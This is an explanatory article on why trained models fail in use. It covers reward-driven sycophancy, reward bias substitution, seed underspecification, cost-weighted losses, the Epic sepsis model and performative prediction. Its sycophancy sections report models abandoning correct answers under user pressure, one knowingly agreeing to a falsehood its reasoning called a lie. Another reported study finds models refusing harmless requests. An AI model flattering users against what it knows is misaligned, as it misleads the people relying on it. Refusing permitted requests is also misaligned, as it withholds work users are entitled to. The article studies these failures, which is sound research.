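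In requirements engineering terms, the requirement (R) was clear, but the specification (S) did not enforce it. The written principle could affect the model only through the examples, rewards and tests that OpenAI built from it. The new mix of rewards gave the principle too little weight, and no launch test directly checked whether the model followed it. How much each change contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

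The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy across 106 models, the company's documentation for GPT-5 also describes a post-training reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

### Correcting one reward bias can strengthen another

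Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that, when subtracted from the reward, keeps optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example with an unearned bonus of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, which restores the original 10%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

Even if the detector works, removing one bias can redirect optimisation towards another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They tested this with length, since reward models often favour long answers. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 *tokens* (words or word fragments). They ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

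| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the repair a success. The penalty probably caused the changes in confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, because training without it had left both at their original levels.

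Hedging may explain the link. A cautious phrase of ten tokens lowers the score by 0.8 points under the largest penalty, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. Removing the phrase therefore improves the score for both reasons, whether or not the caution was justified.

Developers usually test such repairs by checking, on a fixed set of answers, whether the corrected reward still depends on length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these checks cannot show that a repair worked. They construct four cases with identical rewards, corrections and test data, and vary only the starting model. After optimisation, one model improves cleanly, one improves while a different bias grows, one moves to a different bias without improving, and one gets worse. Any score computed on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if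 the tester knows the true quality of each answer, because the models differ in which new answers they learn to produce, and the test set doesn't contain those answers.

A developer therefore has to optimise a model against the corrected reward and measure both the quality of its answers and the biases that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to certify success. For twelve of them, researchers had measured an improvement in an optimised model but had not adequately tracked the other biases. The methods may still have worked. The training experiment covers only one small model and one reward model.

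Length and sycophancy may also be linked. Among 14,375 responses to online posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. Pressure against sycophancy can also have side effects. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

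### When feedback is wrong in only a few cases

Sycophancy affects many kinds of conversation, so developers can measure it once they decide to look. An error confined to one unusual kind of question is much harder to find. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses feedback that is biased on a share α of cases and uninformative on the rest. In the affected cases, raters choose one answer with probability ½ + ε. Gaikwad imagines two worlds that differ in which answer is truly better there, and asks how well a learner can do after n comparisons without knowing which world it is in. The paper's lower bound on the expected loss is

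(γ/4) · exp(−n α κ), with κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the penalty for following the wrong world's answers, and κ is close to 8ε² when ε is small. By this formula, the number of comparisons needed to make the loss small grows in proportion to 1/(αε²).

The derivation is flawed because the comparisons look the same in both of its worlds. Call the answers A and B, and let ε be 0.1. In the first world, A is better, and raters favour the better answer 60% of the time. In the second, B is better, but raters favour the better answer only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. No number of comparisons can therefore be used to distinguish the worlds. The inequality still holds, but it is far too optimistic, because the loss need not shrink as n grows. Gaikwad's proposed remedy, to flag the affected cases and take a majority vote, would choose the worse answer in the second world.

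The dependence on n does make sense if the feedback is weak but right, with raters favouring the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds. It then shows how rarity increases the number of comparisons needed. By the bound Gaikwad uses, a majority vote needs about 150 comparisons from the affected cases to have a 95% chance of identifying the answer that raters favour. If those cases make up 1% of the data, a random sample needs about 15,000 comparisons to include 150 of them. Someone who cannot tell which cases are affected, and looks only at how often raters choose A overall, would see 50.1% instead of 50%, and would need about a million comparisons to distinguish that from chance.

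If the raters are wrong, this effort only confirms their preferences. Finding the mistake requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as an expert's judgement, and someone has to think to check that kind of case.

Optimisation magnifies this mistake as it would any other. With β = 0.1, a 60 to 40 preference for the wrong answer multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58. A model that initially chose evenly between the two answers would then choose the wrong one in 98% of the affected cases, but its overall accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. Gaikwad proposes simulations of such effects but reports no results from them.

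### Sycophancy in models from 2026

More recent models still give way to users, especially in long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who kept finding new arguments for a mistaken view. One set of 100 conversations began with questions that assumed something false, and another with requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model asserted the user's view as generally true within 5 or 25 turns.

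| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't know the correct position to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own results. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the longer conversations measure resistance to persistent pressure rather than everyday behaviour.

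Most of these failures occur even though the model has the correct answer. Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its written reasoning could be read. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of them. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model disagreed until the twelfth turn and then agreed, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

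These results are consistent with training that rewarded agreement, but they don't prove that preference training was responsible. Tang and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. Within 25 turns, the version without post-training endorsed 8% of the stereotypes, compared with 44% for the version trained to follow instructions. But the version without post-training gave repetitive replies that hardly engaged with the user, so its low figure may not reflect any resistance.

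User studies give a more mixed picture of the incentives. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the model was 59.6% accurate by default and 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first. Participants who discussed policy or worked on emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the default. But they did not rate openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

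Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, developers would have less reason to make models more sycophantic, but ratings like those in Naveed and Fain's study would still discourage them from making models more accurate.

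Conlon and Schwardmann also question how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. In their experiment with 1,500 people, the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The tasks were mostly standard economics problems, such as dividing money or forecasting a stock price, so the result may not carry over to someone seeking support for a delusion or an impulsive decision.

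Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, without any change to the models.

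## Why do models with equal test scores behave differently in use?

Biased targets, samples, labels and preferences are all faults in the data. A team can avoid them all and still deploy a model that breaks a requirement, because more than one model usually fits the same data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines an underspecified pipeline as one that can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. These predictors may behave quite differently on cases unlike those in the held-out data.

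In symbols, let F be the family of functions that training searches and R_P(f) the expected loss on the training distribution. The near-best models are

F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ (lowest possible R_P) + ε }

where ε is a difference too small for anyone to care about. The held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it can't tell the members apart.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use a misleading cue. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors draw on the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous, and their judgement may use information that the photograph doesn't contain. The ink therefore helps predict the diagnosis, and a model that ignored it would score worse on held-out photographs. But the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn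 the ink. The hiring and pneumonia models had structural conflicts too, since copying the assessors' prejudice or the asthma pattern improved the score.

In a structural conflict, no member of F* meets the requirement, so retraining always produces the same defect and the developers have to change the data or the target. In an underspecified pipeline, only some members of F* meet the requirement. Retraining may return one that does or one that doesn't, and the developers can require one that does without losing accuracy.

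### One set of case counts, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everyone else is susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

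dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I

Early case counts therefore determine the growth rate β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. For example, if infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days, the counts fit both a short, very contagious illness and a long, less contagious one.

| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.2 per day | 0.3 per day |
| D | 0.5 days | 10 days |
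| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| New infections per case at the start, βD | 1.1 | 3 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 0.4% | 30% |
| Share of people ever infected | 18% | 94% |

Infections stop growing once the susceptible share of the population, S/N, has fallen to 1/(βD). This share is 91% for the short illness and 33% for the long one. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the share infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which gives the figures in the table.

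A held-out test on a few of the early days would score both models equally, but a hospital planner would care a great deal which of these epidemics was coming. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the fitted pair of values depended on the starting guess for D, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The simulated epidemic followed the model's equations exactly, so neither the data nor the family of functions was at fault. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to restrict D and therefore β.

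### Retraining the same model

Nobody can write out the equivalent solutions like this for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They trained the same model many times, changing only a small detail, usually the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests, each checking a required behaviour that the held-out test does not.

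If all the models do equally badly on a stress test, the cause may be a structural conflict, whereas underspecification shows up as variation between the models. The researchers asked how large this variation was, whether small differences in held-out score could have predicted it, and whether it was systematic rather than due to chance. Varying only the seed underestimates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices.

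The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings, and artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

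| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of scores across copies of ResNet-50 was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on damaged images. Scores varied less on ObjectNet, but copies with matching averages still often disagreed on individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary test images from the same categories.

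Simpler models have the problem as well. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Developers usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each, since any member of a cluster predicts about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. All the scores worked about equally well on held-out British participants, but they varied much more among participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The usual rule for choosing a variant from each cluster did no better than random choice on the non-British group.

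One clear medical case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors order more blood tests, and at odder hours, for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore predict the injury partly from hospital routine, which may differ between hospitals. Researchers trained 15 versions with nearly equal held-out scores, then shifted the recorded times of day and removed tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one version were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out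 test, so the pipeline didn't need that cue to score well.

The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Ten versions varied in accuracy on patients with particular skin types, but small samples could explain most of that variation. Only one skin type showed signs of a systematic difference (p = 0.03).

### Language models trained from different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, using five seeds for the initial training and twenty seeds for fine-tuning each resulting model. On language inference, where crowd workers' habits had left clues to the labels, accuracy on the main test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores varied far more on tests designed so that relying on such clues would fail. The seed therefore helps determine how heavily a model relies on the clues that annotation leaves.

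Reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots, can differ in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes for each task. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model on one reward model's scores increased the disagreement, because it moved the language model's answers further from those that raters had compared. Combining the scores of five reward models helped, but it could not remove errors that all five shared.

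*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The paper describes training as largely stable. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and the only two outliers among the fifty runs had shown visible disruptions during training. But the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, that means choosing the same answer about five times in eight. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing, since models this small get many of the questions wrong.

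*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from the same family, trained with five different random seeds, gave to each possible next word. Early in training, the models grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although each was still getting better at predicting text. Larger models later became more alike again across seeds, but the smallest never did. Predictions of rare words, and of nouns and verbs, remained the least stable across seeds.

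Models can split into distinct groups when tested on problems longer than those they were trained on. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, one group could do the longer sums and another mostly failed, so an average over a few seeds would describe neither group.

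Safety can vary with the seed too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. That was the most extreme case, and randomness in generating the answers contributed to the difference. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), even the main benchmark score varied between seeds, by about twice the 3.4 points of sampling error implied by its 1,000 questions, so many apparent differences between training recipes could have been due to chance.

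Other studies found that changing the random seed had little effect. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on grammar tests under thousands of conditions, and the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *TokSuite* (2025), robustness to altered text stayed about the same across three sets of starting values when the order of the data was fixed. These results are compatible with the others because the training data specify some behaviours more fully than others. Every sentence of the training text contains grammar, but a model's answer to a sum longer than any in the training set depends on which rule the network happened to learn.

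Models with equal scores can also respond differently to more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of one partly trained language model, which differed only in the last 500 million tokens of text before fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained them all on the same preference data, which did not target safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version that had last read ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version that had last read text about harmful requests and how to criticise unsafe replies. Training on arithmetic produced a wider gap, with a fall of 16.9 points in the first version and 6.1 in the second.

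The safety text helped only when it came last. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the behaviour that survived was a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement. Still, a developer choosing between the two versions by their scores after fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect them to behave differently.

### Building in what clinicians expect

If F* contains a model that meets the requirement, adding the requirement to training should reduce accuracy little or not at all. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The model predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. After ordinary training, it sometimes predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, all else being equal.

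The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. They built these rules into training as constraints. With and without the constraints, the model had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that it ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. The constraints improved performance when there were only 100 or 200 training cases and made no difference with more. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge reduced performance, so the effect depended on which rules were imposed.

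It is less certain that the clinicians' rules were right about these records. Survival depends on treatment as well as disease, and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would also have contradicted a medical rule that seemed sensible. The two models' equal AUCs give no basis for choosing between them, so the choice depends on outside knowledge. In a separate experiment, six clinicians compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients without knowing how the models differed. Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the explanations were further apart.

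### Putting unequal costs into the loss

A loss function can also lead to a model people don't want, even when it correctly reflects their priorities. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often make the loss count some errors more heavily than others. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this weighting can produce a worse model by the developers' own measure.

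They trained neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays and to classify small photographs from the CIFAR collections. In each experiment, one category mattered 99 times as much as any other. They compared two ways of taking this into account. One was to put the weight of 99 into the training loss. The other was to train with the ordinary loss and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. With two categories, an ordinary probability q becomes

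p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted value of 50%, so the system raises the alarm when a patient's chance is above 1%. This threshold is right if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

They ran each method five times and scored both with the weighted loss that the first method had trained on. They also measured *classification utility*, a weighted score for the final decisions.

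| Category given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (shadowing in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
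| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss in every case than using weights during training. For every condition except infiltration, even the worst run adjusted after training had a lower loss than the best run with weights in training. The final decisions improved less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they did not improve at all.

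Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two effects of a loss. It determines which answer the model should give for a certain level of evidence, and how much training gains from extracting better evidence. The weights have the right effect on the answer but can reduce the gain from better evidence. By the formula above, a 10% chance of pneumonia becomes an output of 92%, and a 50% chance becomes 99%. Learning to tell such patients apart hardly changes the output, so it hardly reduces the loss. For a patient with a 50% chance, working out whether the patient is ill can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.69 without weights, but by only 0.06 with weights that average 1.

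A simpler possible explanation is that heavy weights make training depend on few examples. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, giving one of ten equally common categories a weight of 99 and the others a weight of 1 leaves about as much precision as using 12% of the images with equal weights. Autor and colleagues reject an explanation of this kind because it would predict that unweighted training does better even without the later adjustment, and it doesn't. But a model can learn better probabilities and still need adjusting before it does well on a weighted score, so their argument does not seem to rule this explanation out.

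On either explanation, the problem is in how training optimised the objective. The adjustment amounts to changing a constant in the network's last layer, so weighted training could in principle have produced the better model, but it did not do so from the data it had.

Autor and colleagues recommend training with an ordinary loss that rewards accurate probabilities, then accounting for how serious each kind of error is when turning those probabilities into decisions. Two hospitals with different priorities can then use the same model. Developers still have to make that adjustment, since unweighted models did worse than weighted ones when nobody adjusted them. The recommendation is not a universal rule. Earlier studies of two-category problems found little difference between the methods, and Autor and colleagues did not test situations in which the cases change after training.

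In a parallel case, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment with a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The close scores provided too weak a signal for training, so a language model trained on them ended up worse than ones trained on less accurate but more widely spaced scores.

### Do larger models and more data help?

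In some cases, models trained on more task data, or larger models, differ less from one another. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each version further. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new data, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. When that share was doubled, nearly all the versions scored at least as well as guessing. Nearly all versions of a model three times the size did so with the original tenth. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that their larger models ended training more alike than their smaller ones.

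In other cases, the variation remained despite larger models or more training data. BiT was larger than ResNet-50 and had seen far more images, but its copies still differed much more on several kinds of damaged image than on ordinary ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models still disagreed as their size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. In the prostate-cancer study, the difference between the constrained and unconstrained models shrank as the training set grew, then levelled off. The two still behaved differently when trained on nearly 70,000 patients.

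A theoretical analysis by D'Amour and colleagues supports this. They studied a simple kind of network in which the number of examples and the number of artificial neurons both grow without limit, in a fixed proportion. Two such networks with different random features end up with the same error on ordinary cases, but a small change to the inputs can roughly triple the error of one while barely affecting the other.

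New data helps to choose between competing models only if the models make different predictions about it. In the epidemic, more precise counts from the first few weeks would only give a more precise estimate of β − 1/D. A few weeks of later data, when many people have already been infected, would distinguish the short illness from the long one. Lu and colleagues found something similar for the order of training text. Their safety text saved 9.1 points of refusals when it made up about 1% of all the text so far, but only about half a point when it made up 0.01%. A large amount of earlier training reduced the difference, at least for this behaviour.

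None of these experiments used a model near the size of today's leading systems, which are too expensive to train from scratch many times. The largest repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention produced ten models of seven billion parameters each. Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, but it underestimates the variation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models that shared their initial training agreed much more than those that did not, and they tended to overrate the same answers.

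## How can a model that passes its tests still fail in use?

A good held-out score can mislead even a developer who trains only one model. The test shares any faults in the training data, as OpenAI's pre-launch trials of GPT-4o did. An average score can also hide failures in a small group.

Face analysis is the best-known case. Suresh and Guttag cite Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who found that commercial programs did much worse on dark-skinned women. These women made up only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two benchmarks that developers used to compare such programs. If a program erred on 2% of other faces and 32% of dark-skinned women's faces, its overall error on a benchmark with IJB-A's proportions would be only 3.3%. A shortage of training images probably caused the errors, but the benchmarks did little to reveal them. Developers have since tested some programs on more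 balanced collections.

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, looked at how researchers test their models. They sampled 200 papers on language and computer vision from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model:

- 175 used test data drawn like the training data.
- 53 used other test data, so 142 reported no such test.
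- 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant.
- 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation.

Few papers broke down their results by group, and none analysed fairness. Such tests can suit a researcher comparing a new learning method with an old one, but they are less suitable for deciding whether to release a product. A car maker, for example, needs to know whether its vision system misses pedestrians crossing the road or those on the pavement, but a plain accuracy score counts both misses equally.

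### From a prediction to a decision

A test of the model alone also leaves out the people who act on its output. Their actions are the decision step, h, in Suresh and Guttag's chain of functions.

Some tools predict whether a person will commit a future crime, and courts have used them "off-label" to help decide how long a sentence should be. Even with a perfect forecast of reoffending, a court would not know what sentence the person deserves, or whether a longer one would make reoffending less likely. The tool's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its value in sentencing.

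Off-label use can be less obvious than this. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will need to return within 30 days. Staff might consult it too early in a patient's stay, or during an outpatient visit even though its makers intended it only for inpatients.

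### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. With an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

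The remaining 843 cases give a better idea of how useful the alerts were to doctors. They made up 12% of the 6,971 patients with alerts, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already giving timely antibiotics in most of those cases. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received them in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

The burden also depends on how staff respond. The figure of eight applies if they examine each patient only once, at the first alert. If they re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

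Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, it argued that the 183 patients were the ones the model was meant to find, since clinicians often recognise the others themselves. It also objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients and had not tuned the model to the hospital. But Epic itself has recommended a threshold of 6. Its point about the 183 patients is stronger, because the model might have been worth using despite its low AUC if alerts had led to earlier treatment for them. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at another health system, Prisma Health, that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, but the association may have other causes.

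Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from a difference in the prediction target. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, only that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

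The model's inputs may have added to the problem. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of the health data reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once a patient shows symptoms, so these orders help a model identify sepsis but may come too late to serve as a warning.

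### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems, with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

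| Measure | Original | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. This suggests that its scores don't just reflect what clinicians already suspect.

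Performance still depended heavily on the hospital. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have performed very differently. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis from the evaluation.

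A model can have a high AUC and still produce many false alerts, partly because the AUC depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. A per-patient analysis counts a success if a patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. A per-prediction analysis assesses each score by whether sepsis followed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the per-prediction figure is more relevant to one that sends a nurse to the bedside at every alert.

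Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the second version saves lives, and these figures do not measure it. They point out that using the model could have distorted their results. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor might order these because of an alert, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, so the distortion was probably small.

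### When predictions change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

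PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z coming from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the loss. Developers who retrain on recent data find the best model for the distribution that the previous model produced. If retraining returns the same model, that model is *performatively stable*.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be turned into a bank with two equally common kinds of applicant, risky (x = 1) and safe (x = −1). The model predicts a default rate of ½ + θx, and the actual rate is

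½ + μx + εθx

where μ is the original difference in risk and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let both be 0.2. Before the bank uses a model, θ is 0 and 70% of risky applicants default.

| Round | Prediction for risky applicants | Share who then default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2, after retraining | 74% | 74.8% |
| After many rounds | 75% | 75% |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but five in every hundred risky applicants default because of the model. Safe applicants, who get cheaper loans, default correspondingly less. A developer would see the score improve, with the average squared error falling from 0.21 for the best model of the original data to about 0.19, because the two groups have become easier to tell apart.

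Minimising performative risk does not solve this problem. That risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33, which predicts that 83% of risky applicants will default and brings their actual default rate to about 77%. Exaggerating the chance of default makes outcomes more predictable, which lowers performative risk by more than the inaccurate prediction raises it. A bank that wants fewer defaults among risky applicants must add that aim to the objective separately.

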